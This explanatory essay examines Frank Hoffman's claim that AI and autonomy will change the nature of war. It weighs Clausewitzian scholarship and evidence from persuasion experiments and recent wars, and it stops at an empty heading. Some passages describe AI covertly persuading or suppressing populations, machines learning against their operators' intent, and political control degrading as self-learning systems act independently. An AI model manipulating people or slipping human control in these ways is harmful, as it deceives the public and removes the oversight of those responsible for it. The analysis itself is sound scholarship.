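# Frank Hoffman on AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of War

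## Hoffman's work at the National Defense University and the ideas it uses

Frank G. Hoffman is an American strategist and retired Marine infantry officer who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous weapons will change the nature of war as well as the way armed forces fight it. *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (Hoffman, 2017) makes this case in terms taken from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose unfinished book *On War* was published after his death in 1831. The claim departs mildly from what military professionals are usually taught, which is that technology alters how people fight but never what war is. Hoffman accepts much of that teaching. He expects war to remain violence under political direction, full of chance and error, however many machines take part. But he disputes that the elements of war's nature keep the same weight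 and the same relations to each other as technology changes.

### Career and writings

Hoffman served in the 2nd and 3rd Marine Divisions and retired from the Marine Corps Reserve in 2001 as a lieutenant colonel. From 2001 to 2008, according to Policy Forum's *Frank Hoffman*, he was a research fellow at the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory, where he assessed future threats. He became known for his work on hybrid warfare, in which an opponent mixes conventional weapons, guerrilla tactics, terrorism and crime in one campaign. A press report on the website of CNAS, a Washington think tank, credits him with coining the term, while the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Hybrid Warfare* (2025) credits him with helping to popularize it.

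Hoffman joined the Institute for National Strategic Studies in June 2011, according to RUSI's *Dr Frank Hoffman*, and became a Distinguished Research Fellow there. The institute is the research arm of the National Defense University in Washington, which teaches officers and officials. Since 1984 it has done research for the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the armed services and the combatant commands, and its researchers also teach at the university. One of its current programs covers future warfare, including autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. During his time at the institute, Hoffman also served in 2017 as a special assistant to the Secretary of Defense, James Mattis, and worked on the 2018 National Defense Strategy. His writings on AI nevertheless express his own views, not the Pentagon's.

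He retired from the institute in 2024. He is now a Senior Non-Resident Fellow at the University of South Florida's Global and National Security Institute (GNSI) and sits on the Board of Advisors of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a think tank in Philadelphia.

His writings on AI and the nature of war, in order, are:

- Winter 2017–18: *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?*, in *Parameters*, the US Army War College's journal.
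- May 2018: *Winter Isn't Coming, but HAL's Grandkids Are*, a review of Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* for the website War on the Rocks.
- November 2018: *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War*, a talk at West Point, published in January 2019.
- 2019: *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, an article in *Orbis* on machine calculation as a possible new element in war.
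- February 2026: *AI and Critical Thinking*, an essay on officers' judgement in *Futura Doctrina*, Mick Ryan's newsletter on the future of war.
- June 2026: *The Pentagonian Test*, an essay in the same newsletter that adds technology and economics to Clausewitz's scheme.

### Nature, character and the trinity

Military writers use "nature" and "character" as technical terms. The nature of war is what distinguishes it from, for example, a riot or a trade dispute. On the usual account, which Hoffman repeats, war is a violent contest of opposing wills, driven by politics. The character of war is how people fight in a given time and place, and it changes with technology, law, ethics and culture. When European infantry replaced the pike with the musket and bayonet, the character of war changed, but its nature stayed the same because rulers were still using organized violence to impose their will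 on other rulers.

A short list of essential features allows only a yes or a no (either an event has them or it isn't war), and Hoffman wants to talk about degrees. So he turns to the trinity, Clausewitz's account of three tendencies that interact in every war. It occupies a single page of the eight books of *On War*, and it remains popular with defense scholars and officers, as Echevarria (2017) noted in *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature*. The tendencies are these:

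- Passion, which Hoffman classes as irrational: violence, hatred and enmity.
- Chance, which he classes as nonrational: the play of probability, together with the commander's creative response to it, which Clausewitz called genius.
- Reason: war's subordination to policy. The people who make policy set the war's aims and control its conduct.

Friction, which is closely related to chance, is Clausewitz's word for everything that makes action in war harder and less predictable than planned, such as a truck breaking down, an exhausted sentry, an order that arrives too late or a mistaken report. Writers often pair it with "fog", a commander's uncertainty about what is happening.

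Clausewitz also linked each tendency with a part of the state. In Terence Holmes's summary, passion mainly concerns the people, chance mainly the commander and the army, and policy is the business of government. Many American readers took the people, army and government to be the trinity itself, as Colonel Harry Summers did in *On Strategy*, an influential study of the US defeat in Vietnam. Hoffman treats those links as secondary. In his view, the people are the main source of passion but not the only one, since soldiers hate too and irrational motives affect even the most careful cabinet. He repeated the point in June 2026.

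If the trinity consists of tendencies, replacing soldiers with robots does not by itself remove any part of it. One has to work out how the machines would affect hatred, chance and political control, and Hoffman takes on that task. If the trinity were instead people, army and government, an army of robots would seem to remove one of the three, which would be enough to settle the argument that war's nature had changed.

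Clausewitz compares the interaction of the tendencies to an object suspended between three magnets. An iron weight swinging on a string above three magnets veers towards one and then another along an irregular path, and a slightly different push would have sent it along a different path. Hoffman describes the image a little loosely, as three suspended magnets that attract and repel each other, but he correctly concludes that the tendencies have no fixed ranking or proportions. He therefore objects to the textbook habit of drawing the trinity as a triangle, and quotes Clausewitz's warning that a theory which fixed an arbitrary relationship between the tendencies would be "totally useless". From this he argues, relying on Echevarria's reading of Clausewitz, that new ways of fighting can shift the relations among the tendencies and so alter war's nature in degree.

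### The seven military revolutions

Hoffman's history comes from *The Dynamics of Military Revolution, 1300–2050* (2001), a volume that the historians MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray edited. A military revolution, in their sense, is an upheaval in politics and society that nobody controls, predicts or foresees. It recasts society and the state as well as armed forces, and it changes how much military power a state can create and project. A better rifle would not qualify. The effects also add up, so that a later revolution builds on the earlier ones without displacing them. Knox and Murray identified five and pointed to a sixth in progress, the Information Age. Hoffman adds a seventh, the age of autonomy:

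| Revolution | What Hoffman lists under it |
|---|---|
| 1. Westphalian system (the European order of sovereign states after 1648) | Taxes and banking to finance wars; professional militaries |
| 2. French Revolution | National mobilization; mass armies of conscripts |
| 3. Industrial Revolution | Mass production, standardization and large-scale economic exploitation |
| 4. World Wars I and II | Combined arms, armored blitzkrieg, aircraft carriers, bombers and jets |
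| 5. Nuclear weapons and missiles | Nuclear weapons; intercontinental ballistic missiles |
| 6. Information Revolution | Command and control, instant global reach, imagery; online mobilization by violent extremists |
| 7. Autonomous Revolution | Autonomous weapons, robot swarms in several domains, self-organizing defenses, big data analytics, machine learning and deep learning |

The table's early rows list changes in the state and the economy, but the last row lists only technologies, so the table alone does not show that autonomy meets Knox and Murray's test. Hoffman asserted at West Point that autonomy "will recast society and the state". Any support he has for this claim comes more from his predictions about public feeling and political control than from the technologies in the table.

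It is also awkward for Hoffman to predict a kind of revolution that by definition nobody foresees. He partly concedes this: he told the West Point audience that his seventh revolution was a thought experiment about an unknowable future, and the 2017 paper includes the warning that no one will anticipate all of the revolution's consequences. He also can't rely on Murray's authority for his conclusion, because he himself cites Murray as a skeptic who thinks no amount of computing power can remove war's uncertainty.

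### What counts as autonomous

Hoffman takes his definition of autonomy from the Defense Science Board (2016), a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense. The board defined a system as autonomous if it can independently devise and choose among different courses of action to reach a goal, based on its knowledge of the world, itself and the situation. The board distinguished this from automation. A machine that can only follow prescriptive rules is automated, however fast or lethal it is. The board also held that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense. In its account, a system has autonomy because someone has delegated decisions to it within set limits.

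The definition covers software that plans or advises, which the board called autonomy at rest, as well as robots and vehicles, which it called autonomy in motion. This breadth suits Hoffman's argument, which concerns software that advises generals at least as much as it concerns drones. The term "autonomous weapon" is narrower and means a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

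Hoffman does not always follow the board's definition of autonomy. His first example of an autonomous weapon is a German torpedo from World War II that homed in on sound. Under the board's definition, the torpedo seems automated rather than autonomous, because it did not compose plans. Hoffman's looser usage treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so weapons have had some of it for decades, and the Navy's and Army's current missile defenses have some too. The board's stricter definition requires the ability to compose plans, which would be new.

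### Why the Pentagon was asking

Others had also raised the question. The US Army's Training and Doctrine Command had forecast in 2017 that the coming technological shifts might challenge "the very nature of warfare itself". The same year Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Pentagon's leading advocate of AI, told a conference at the Applied Physics Laboratory that most people agreed AI and robotics would change how wars are fought, but that he was "starting to believe very, very deeply" that AI would also change war's nature. Breaking Defense's *War Without Fear* quotes his remarks, including his joke that he had waited to say so until his boss, Mattis, was out of the country.

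Work summed up the nature of war as a collision of will, fear, uncertainty and chance, and asked what happens to fear when much of the action is between unmanned systems. He expected learning machines to give more commanders *coup d'oeil*, Clausewitz's term for the rapid grasp of a truth that others would miss or see only after long study. He also expected more surprise, because observers can learn something about a new tank from a parade but can find out what an enemy's AI can do only in battle. These changes did not depend on letting machines make the decision to kill. Work said in the same speech that the United States would not design weapons that decide what target to hit. He said people would give a weapon a list of targets, and if it could not find one, it would destroy itself or dive into the sea.

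Nine months later Mattis began to doubt as well. On February 17, 2018, on a flight home from Europe, a reporter asked him what intelligent machines would do to war in the long run. Aaron Mehta reported that Mattis said he was "certainly questioning" his old premise that war's fundamental nature stays the same, but did not have the answers yet. AFP's *Artificial intelligence poses questions for nature of war* (2018) also reported his remarks that people flew the drones of the day, but that later weapons might learn, adapt and fire by themselves. He thought that if war ever ran entirely on automatic pilot, with everyone a spectator, it would no longer serve a political purpose.

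The two officials had different worries. Mattis's main concern was the loss of political purpose, whereas Work's summary of war's nature does not mention politics. Hoffman's use of the trinity usefully covers both Work's concern with fear and genius and Mattis's concern with political control, while treating them as separate questions.

### The AI of 2017 and the AI of 2026

The 2017 paper is less reliable on the technology than on Clausewitz. Hoffman wrote that the world remained "at least a decade or more away from deep-learning AI becoming a reality", but deep learning was already in wide use. It is a way of building programs out of many layers of simple computing units, whose connections the program adjusts as it trains on data. Hoffman's own evidence for the speed of progress included two programs that play the board game Go. One had learned from a large stock of earlier play, while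 the newer one had only the rules and three days of games against itself. These were evidently AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, from Google's DeepMind, and both used deep learning. Elsewhere, Hoffman himself describes deep learning as "being introduced at this time".

Hoffman's 2017 sentence was wrong when it appeared, but he probably meant something more general than deep learning. His next two pieces support that reading and give a coherent forecast. In the May 2018 review, he said that machines with narrow, task-specific AI were already here. He thought the AI in a forecast by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with robots that work in swarms, make autonomous decisions and deliver lethal force, was at least a decade away. In November 2018 he put "autonomy beyond narrow task-specific applications" a decade or two off.

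AI has advanced faster in software than the coherent version implied. As of December 2026, eight years after the West Point talk, general-purpose deep-learning models write code, do mathematical research and work as agents, often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This success doesn't show that they would be reliable in combat, where the opponent is trying to deceive the machine and the data may be bad.

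In February 2026, Hoffman called the state of the art in AI "fragile or jagged", meaning that its abilities are uneven, and wrote that AI was still unproven in the military profession. But he saw it producing results in wartime intelligence and targeting. He now expects AI agents to pursue the aims of a campaign alongside people, with the human commander as the dominant partner.

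## What it would mean for war's nature to change

Hoffman's claim that autonomy will change war's nature rests on four premises, though he doesn't number them:

1. War's nature lies in three tendencies (passion, chance and reason) whose relation to one another varies.
2. Changes in how people fight can alter the strength and proportion of those tendencies.
3. An alteration of that sort is a change in war's nature.
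4. Autonomy will bring one about.

The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone, and the first two premises are meant to make those believable. Premise 4 is a forecast, and whether it is right depends on evidence about public feeling, friction and political control. Premise 3 is a claim about what should count as a change in war's nature, so someone could reject it while accepting everything else Hoffman believes about war and machines.

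Hoffman states premise 1 when he writes that war's nature "never existed in isolation but was always the product of the interactions" among its elements. For premise 2 he relies on Antulio Echevarria, a historian at the US Army War College. In *Globalization and the Nature of War* (2003), Echevarria argued that a new weapon or technique can make war more or less violent or uncertain, but will probably never eliminate either violence or uncertainty. Hoffman calls this a change in degree and concludes that war's nature can change in degree too. He gives no separate argument for that last step, which is premise 3, but asks whether people set the standard too high when they demand the elimination of a whole tendency.

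In his monograph, Echevarria found that globalization was strengthening political control of war, making hostility more critical and perhaps adding to chance. Although all three tendencies were changing, he concluded that war "remains essentially Clausewitzian in nature", so the monograph does not supply the missing argument.

Premise 1 doesn't settle the matter either, because it has two readings. On the first, variation is part of war's fixed nature, just as the sides of a triangle can vary in length without changing the nature of triangles. On the second, war's nature is its current mixture of tendencies, and premise 3 follows. Similarly, if a patient man becomes irritable and reckless after an illness, his friends may well say that his nature has changed, although he had some temper and recklessness before.

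### What Clausewitz wrote

Echevarria's 2017 article gave good reason to doubt that Clausewitz thought war's nature never changes, though many officers who hold that view believe they got it from him. Clausewitz wrote that the nature of war had changed both in a declaration he drafted in the spring of 1812, explaining why he and several fellow officers were resigning rather than serve in the corps that Prussia had to provide for Napoleon's army, and in an essay he drafted in 1813 on how to organize a militia. In both he gave the French Revolution as the cause, because it had raised the level of enmity and drawn whole peoples into the fighting.

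These two documents are weaker evidence than they look, because Clausewitz wrote them on behalf of a group and for a political purpose, and people who want a militia have a motive to say that war has changed. *On War* is better evidence. In a chapter he revised between 1828 and 1830, Clausewitz called the nature of war composite and variable. In Book VIII he described eighteenth-century wars as so half-hearted that their whole nature had changed, which Echevarria paraphrases as "contrary to its true nature". The paraphrase implies two natures, one that governments changed and a "true" one that they departed from.

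The best-known evidence is Clausewitz's comparison of war to a chameleon. In the translation by Michael Howard and Peter Paret (1976), which most English readers use, war is "more than a true chameleon that slightly adapts its characteristics". Hoffman rightly distrusts this wording. Melvin (2022), in *Revisiting the Translators and Translations of Clausewitz's On War*, printed the German beside two older translations. Clausewitz wrote that war is a chameleon "weil er in jedem konkreten Falle seine Natur etwas ändert", because in each concrete case it changes its nature somewhat. J. J. Graham kept "nature" in 1873, but F. N. Maude replaced it with "colour" in his 1908 revision of Graham's translation. Hoffman quotes a more literal version and credits it to Werner Hahlweg, but Hahlweg edited the German text, and the English translation is Echevarria's, from the 2003 monograph.

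Scholars also dispute what it means for war to be *more* than a chameleon. Villacres and Bassford (1995), in *Reclaiming the Clausewitzian Trinity*, reasoned that a chameleon changes only its color, so Clausewitz must have meant that war can take radically different forms. Echevarria (2008), in *Dueling Natures*, similarly contrasted the chameleon, whose organs stay fixed, with war, which can change the proportions of its three tendencies and remain war. The German text fits this reading less well than the English does. In the German, Clausewitz calls war a chameleon because its nature changes, and then adds that war is also a trinity.

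Holmes (2022), in *Clausewitz's "Strange Trinity" and the Dysfunctionality of War*, found radical variation in a different phrase. In Howard and Paret's translation, which Hoffman quotes, the three tendencies are "variable in their relationship to one another", but in the German they are "of variable magnitude". Holmes pointed out that Clausewitz set no limit to this variation, so one tendency could grow until it overruled the other two. The German therefore supports premises 1 and 2 more firmly than the English text Hoffman uses.

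Clausewitz was willing to write that war's nature changes, which is a problem for anyone who cites him for the opposite view. But the chameleon sentence is also awkward for Hoffman, because Clausewitz writes there that war changes its nature somewhat in *each* case. If Hoffman means that kind of change, it happens in every war and does not require a military revolution. Clausewitz's usage is not binding, however. Echevarria allowed in 2017 that modern practitioners may disagree with Clausewitz on any point.

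### The case for an unchanging nature

Colin Gray, Williamson Murray and Christopher Mewett published these views before Hoffman's paper, so none of them was answering him. Together they make a better case than any of them does alone.

Mewett's *Understanding War's Enduring Nature Alongside its Changing Character* (2014) objects to a think tank's program on the future of war, which had described technology as driving changes in the nature of warfare. Mewett starts from the usual definition of war's nature and argues that an event lacking any part of it is not war. He treats the relationship among the three parts of the trinity, which varies, as part of a particular war's *character*. Hoffman cites this essay when he introduces the distinction between nature and character, and he adopts Mewett's definition of war's nature almost word for word. He doesn't mention that Mewett, two paragraphs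 later, rejects what became premise 3.

Mewett's reasoning is strong. The nature of war is whatever all wars have in common. Tartar raids and Napoleon's campaigns, two of Clausewitz's examples, were both wars, but hatred, chance and policy had different weights in them. No particular mixture of the three is therefore part of war's nature, so a change in the mixture doesn't change that nature.

In *Modern Strategy* (1999), which Hoffman quotes, Gray wrote that "there is a unity to all strategic experience" and that nothing essential changes in the nature and function of war. If he is right, this common element matters because it lets a commander learn from wars fought with quite different weapons. But in a monograph for the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, Gray also found the concept of revolutionary change in warfare useful, with reservations, and insisted that the political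 context matters most.

In the passage that Hoffman quotes, Murray traces uncertainty to an enemy's "capacity to adapt in unexpected ways". More sensors and faster processors can reduce ignorance about where the enemy's tanks are, but not about a choice that the enemy hasn't yet made and may make because of those sensors.

These arguments are of different kinds and are easy to confuse. Mewett's is true by definition. A conflict that lost its violence or its politics would no longer be war, so no discovery about AI could count against him. Murray makes a claim about the world, which could prove false if machines became very good at predicting opponents. A skeptic who wants to tell the Pentagon that AI will not dispel the fog of war needs Murray's claim, because Mewett's definition is not a forecast.

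### How much of the dispute is verbal

Garard and Friedman (2019) based their argument in *Clausewitzian Alchemy and the Modern Character of War*, published in *Orbis* the same year as Hoffman's article there, on current conflicts rather than forecasts about machines. They argued that the dominant relationships between the components of war's nature are changing, but the nature itself is not. This position makes the disagreement look very small. In their view, the ties that linked passion, chance and reason to the people, the military and the state in Clausewitz's day no longer prevail, and the three tendencies can combine with the three institutions in countless ways. They classed three large shifts, including the "atomization of political power" and the meeting of strategy with politics, as changes in war's character.

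It is hard to find a general fact about war on which Hoffman disagrees with Garard and Friedman. All three think that passion, chance and reason operate in every war and that the relations among them shift. Hoffman calls this shift a change in war's nature, but Garard and Friedman do not. Dictionaries don't settle the question because, as Echevarria complained in 2008, they treat "nature" and "character" as near synonyms. He suggested that people who call war's nature unchanging mean that certain tendencies occur in every war, though the tendencies themselves fluctuate, sometimes wildly. War then has "an unchanging nature that is itself changeable", a formula he found awkward but accepted. In *Rethinking Clausewitz's Chameleon* (2023), Bollman and Sjøgren proposed dropping the division between nature and character and placing the phenomena of war on a continuum between stability and change.

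The wider dispute is only partly about words, though. It is also about what Clausewitz meant, with textual evidence on both sides, and about how far a given technology will move each tendency and whether it could push one of them close to zero. The choice of words has also had practical consequences. Echevarria recalled that in the 1990s, advocates of airpower said information technology would lift the fog of war and so change its nature, while advocates of land and sea power said its nature was permanent. If the airpower advocates were right, the United States would not need large reserves as a hedge against surprise and could cut its forces.

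### Three test cases

Premise 3 can be tested on cases where the facts are reasonably clear, such as the *levée en masse* of 1793, by which the French government put the entire citizenry at the disposal of the state. Clausewitz wrote in 1812 that earlier wars had resembled a quarrel between two duelists, fought with "moderation and caution", and that war had since become a struggle of whole nations. All three tendencies had changed. Citizen-soldiers brought a new enthusiasm, which let Napoleon take greater risks in the field and pursue aims closer to conquest than to bargaining. By premise 3, this was a change in war's nature, and Clausewitz also described it that way.

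Clausewitz probably exaggerated how much war had changed. Echevarria thinks he judged the older wars too harshly, and points to the Seven Years' War of 1756–63. Frederick the Great's history of that war reported about 853,000 battle deaths, though modern research suggests the figure may be too high. The war had also bankrupted nearly every major combatant by 1762.

Premise 2 faces a more serious difficulty. Mewett asked whether the *levée* helped to destroy monarchy, or whether collapsing authority and new political ideals forced governments to reorganize their armies. He leaned towards the second explanation. If he was right, then in the best historical example of a change in war's nature, politics altered both the way of fighting and the strength of the tendencies. Clausewitz's explanation didn't involve any new weapon. Hoffman's argument requires that machines can change the trinity, and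 the *levée* doesn't show that they can.

Nuclear weapons are a better example for Hoffman because the technology clearly came first. In 2003, Echevarria cited the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union made treaties to prevent escalation to nuclear war. One could describe this as a shift in proportions, with policy gaining weight as the possible violence grew, but it is unclear which war underwent the shift. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and in a nuclear war the violence might exceed any aim a government could have. Nuclear weapons strengthen political control while they remain unused but could overwhelm it once launched, so how Premise 3 applies to them depends on which war is meant.

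People who say that AI will change what war is usually have in mind a battle between machines. Hoffman thinks chance would still play a part in such a battle, because the machines would interact unpredictably and each side would exploit flaws in the other's. Fear and hatred would vanish from the battlefield, but not necessarily from the populations at home. Governments would still have sent the machines for a reason. The proportions of chance, passion and reason would have shifted a long way, so premise 3 implies that war's nature would have changed, while Mewett would say that war had only taken on a strange new character.

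Whether such a fight is violent in the relevant sense depends on why the losing side gives in. If it gave in merely because its robots had lost, the event would be closer to a contest by champions than to a war. In practice, it would presumably give in because the winning machines could now attack people. That threat keeps the battle within Mewett's definition of war.

In *Artificial Intelligence Changing the Nature of War*, which closely follows Hoffman's 2017 paper, Morton considers it reasonable to assume that war's nature would fundamentally change if machines replaced humans on the battlefield. She reasons that war would then lose its social and political context. This seems too quick for a battle that a government has ordered, since the government still provides that context, but it is right if nobody directs the machines and the fighting serves no human purpose. Morton does not expect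 that to happen because she thinks politicians are unlikely to cede control.

### Whether the threshold is too low

Critics of Hoffman can object that premise 3 implies that every major weapon changes war's nature. The machine gun raised the level of violence, and radio altered uncertainty. According to Hoffman's table, there have already been six military revolutions, and at least one of them probably shifted the balance among passion, chance and reason. Autonomy would then change war's nature in roughly the way several earlier inventions did, which would make the claim much less interesting.

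Hoffman's suggestion that the usual standard is too high has some merit. If a change counts only when it completely eliminates a tendency, and anything without that tendency is no longer war, then no change can ever qualify. But Hoffman doesn't propose a better standard.

Echevarria's 2017 article offers a partial answer. He concluded that in most cases only war's character varies, but that "every now and then its entire nature changes". His main example, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, suggests what might set the rare cases apart. The shift was large, involved all three tendencies, and forced other states to respond. Prussia's leaders failed to appreciate it in 1806 and lost badly, but by 1813 Prussia had reformed its institutions and could field more than 260,000 troops. Such a threshold would exclude the radio and probably the machine gun. It would also make Hoffman's case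 harder to prove, because he would have to show that autonomy will have effects on that scale. His 2017 summary doesn't go that far. He writes that autonomy "will change the nature of war in several ways", but most of the effects he lists are things it *could* or *can* do. The main exception is his claim that AI will augment the judgement of experienced commanders.

### How both of Hoffman's claims can be true

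A page after that summary, Hoffman writes that war's essence as politically directed violence "will remain its most enduring aspect". Earlier in the paper, he says that the nature of war captures its essence. Taken together, these statements come close to a contradiction, because war's nature is supposed to change while the essence it captures endures.

Hoffman's claims are easier to reconcile if "nature" has two senses. In the narrow sense, war's nature is its essence, the features without which an event would not be war. In the wide sense, it also includes how strong each tendency is and how the three affect one another. On this reading, autonomy will change war's nature only in the wide sense. Clausewitz seems to have needed the same two senses when he described eighteenth-century wars. "Most enduring" could instead mean only that the essence will outlast everything else, but Hoffman also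 writes that violence, human factors and chance "will certainly remain", so he is not predicting slow decay.

This reading makes the paper consistent, and Hoffman probably intended it, since he repeatedly refers to change "in degree". The reading also makes his thesis more modest than its wording suggests, since Garard and Friedman could accept the thesis if it used different terms.

Even so, his claim that war's essence endures is conditional. War will remain an instrument of policy, he writes, "as long as humans are responsible for directing war", for writing the code and for maintaining the machines. Elsewhere in the paper he asks, but does not answer, whether very fast decisions would delegate political direction to machines, weaken it or eliminate it, and whether war's nature or only its conduct would then have changed. Weakening political direction would be another change of degree,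 but eliminating it would remove part of what he calls war's essence. His claim that the essence endures would then be wrong, even if one distinguishes between two senses of "nature".

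## Effects of autonomy on public passion, friction and political control

Hoffman set out the effects he expected in a table at the end of his 2017 paper. He divided them between the strategic level, where governments and senior headquarters work, and the tactical level, where units fight. Apart from the entries on commanders' judgement, they are:

| Tendency | Strategic level | Tactical level |
|---|---|---|
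| Passion | Bots and social media campaigns manipulate or suppress populations; AI makes media more potent and frequent; societies grow less willing to accept casualties | Civic engagement may fall if robots do the winning or losing; fewer casualties make long wars easier to sustain |
| Chance | Machines interact with adversaries in ways nobody foresaw; leaders unprepared for fast decisions may miscalculate; intelligence may become clearer and less biased | Fatigue and fear cause fewer mishaps |
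| Reason | Decisions speed up; low perceived costs make starting a war easier; disinformation has more openings; political control may degrade if self-learning robots act independently | Defensive systems respond before people can, displacing human decisions to initiate warfare |

Experiments on persuasion and the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran now provide evidence on several of these effects.

### Inflaming or quieting the public

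Hoffman argued that because so many people get their news from social media and the internet, anyone who can post there can reach them. Software can write more messages, send them more often and tailor them to each reader. A government could use this to stir up or calm its own population, and a foreign adversary could try the same. He thought the technique was old and that only its speed and scale were new.

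AI can change people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In later experiments, the AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and was more than three times as effective as they were at raising real money for Save the Children.

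The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. The apparent effect of volume fits Hoffman's emphasis on the mass of messages, although he imagined them spread across a population rather than concentrated in one conversation, as they were in the experiment.

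However, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. It also depends on people agreeing to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups: a chatbot that argued covertly against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose, an ordinary chatbot, or an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla concluded that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone to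 sit through an argument.

That is a serious objection to Hoffman, since propaganda has to reach people who did not ask for it. Tadepalli (2026) makes a broader objection in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, yet there is no evidence of their persuasive power outside the studies. Because covert campaigns are hard to observe, this lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring.

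Attitudes to an economic policy are also very different from hatred of an enemy. The closest experiment may be in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), where 3,996 Americans talked with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the rise. A wartime government might be able to keep such corrections from its public.

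For that reason, Hoffman's claim about suppression is more plausible than his claim about inflaming people. Suppression depends more on controlling the channel than on arguing well, and his examples are China's hopes of using AI for "social management" and Russia's state-controlled television. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2024), in *From Ukraine to Gaza*, reported that AI served both purposes during the war in Gaza, amplifying content that supported Israel's account and scanning activists' profiles to suppress pro-Palestinian messages. They did not measure the effect on public opinion.

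### Wars at lower risk

Hoffman's other claim about passion is that robots will weaken the public's connection to its wars. If machines do the fighting, fewer families have someone in danger, so people take less interest in the war and in the armed forces. The government then risks less politically by fighting. It becomes more willing to start what Hoffman calls cabinet wars, which involve few core national interests, and can sustain them for longer. Hoffman adds that the public may come to see sending people into combat at all as a sign of failed policy. A government could then find it harder to send soldiers, even while machines make it more willing to fight.

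The early steps of this argument don't require autonomy. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that it could continue operations over Libya past the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day limit without its approval. The administration reasoned in part that the operations involved no American ground troops and no sustained exchange of fire. Low risk to Americans thus helped free the executive from a legal check, as Hoffman would expect.

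But people notice a war's cost and whether it is succeeding, as well as its casualties. The American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, made heavy use of AI, some of it to protect aircrews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) cites an Air Force general who credited AI with cutting the time needed to get intelligence to the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months into the war, American support was still plunging, and President Trump and Vice President Vance had acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the November midterm elections.

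This is weak evidence against Hoffman, because the United States did not fight with robots alone and Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. The war had also continued despite its unpopularity. Still, the case shows that a government can lose public support in a war that relies heavily on machines.

*L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (De Roucy-Rochegonde, 2026) cites President Zelensky's announcement in April 2026 that Ukraine's army had taken an enemy position using only robots and drones, for the first time in history. Ukraine is defending its own territory, so its war is not a cabinet war. Hoffman's mechanism should therefore be strongest in wars of choice, and his reference to "few core national interests" suggests that he had those in mind.

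### Friction in data and software

Hoffman expects friction from human weakness to shrink at the tactical level, because machines do not get tired or frightened. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel on a ship within range of enemy aircraft. Steadier machines might prevent some such accidents.

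Hoffman expects autonomy to create new friction through mechanical failures, algorithms that degrade, and machines that learn "in a way inconsistent with intent". He expects opponents to exploit these flaws. At headquarters, AI should make intelligence clearer and less biased, but commanders will be more likely to miscalculate if an enemy has corrupted their databases. Both predictions can be true, because people tend to stop checking a source that is usually right.

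Autonomy removes some friction. In Ukraine, jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, but Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde explain that onboard AI lets the drone continue its mission. Without the link, however, the operator can't correct the drone or call it back.

Israel's Lavender software, used in Gaza, is the clearest case of an AI system producing errors in war. It estimated how likely a person was to belong to an armed group by comparing their communications with those of known members, and it treated frequent changes of phone as one sign of membership. According to Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde, journalists and human rights activists also changed phones often, as did people displaced by the bombing, who used whatever phones they could find to contact their families. The algorithm therefore became less reliable as the bombing changed how people used phones. The system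 reportedly had an error rate of 10 percent.

AI's role in a second case is less clear. On the first day of the Iran war, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, killing 156 civilians by O'Connor's count and 168 people by de Roucy-Rochegonde's. Amnesty International blamed outdated intelligence, and de Roucy-Rochegonde adds that no AI program had identified it as outdated. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by late November.

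Armies have always acted on old information, and the errors that result are largely of a familiar kind, but they can now multiply faster. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which merely copies existing military tasks "can speed up that type of error". American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left little time to discover a bad assumption before acting on it again. Neither Lavender nor Minab is a known case of a machine that kept learning in the field and drifted from its purpose. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde treat that as a risk, much as Hoffman did.

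Even Amir Husain, the head of an AI company and an enthusiast for machine-speed war, agrees with Hoffman that chance will remain part of war. C4ISRNET (2017) asked him whether such a war would make Clausewitz's comparison of war to gambling obsolete. Husain said no, and claimed only that the technology would make good outcomes more likely.

### Hyperwar and delegation in advance

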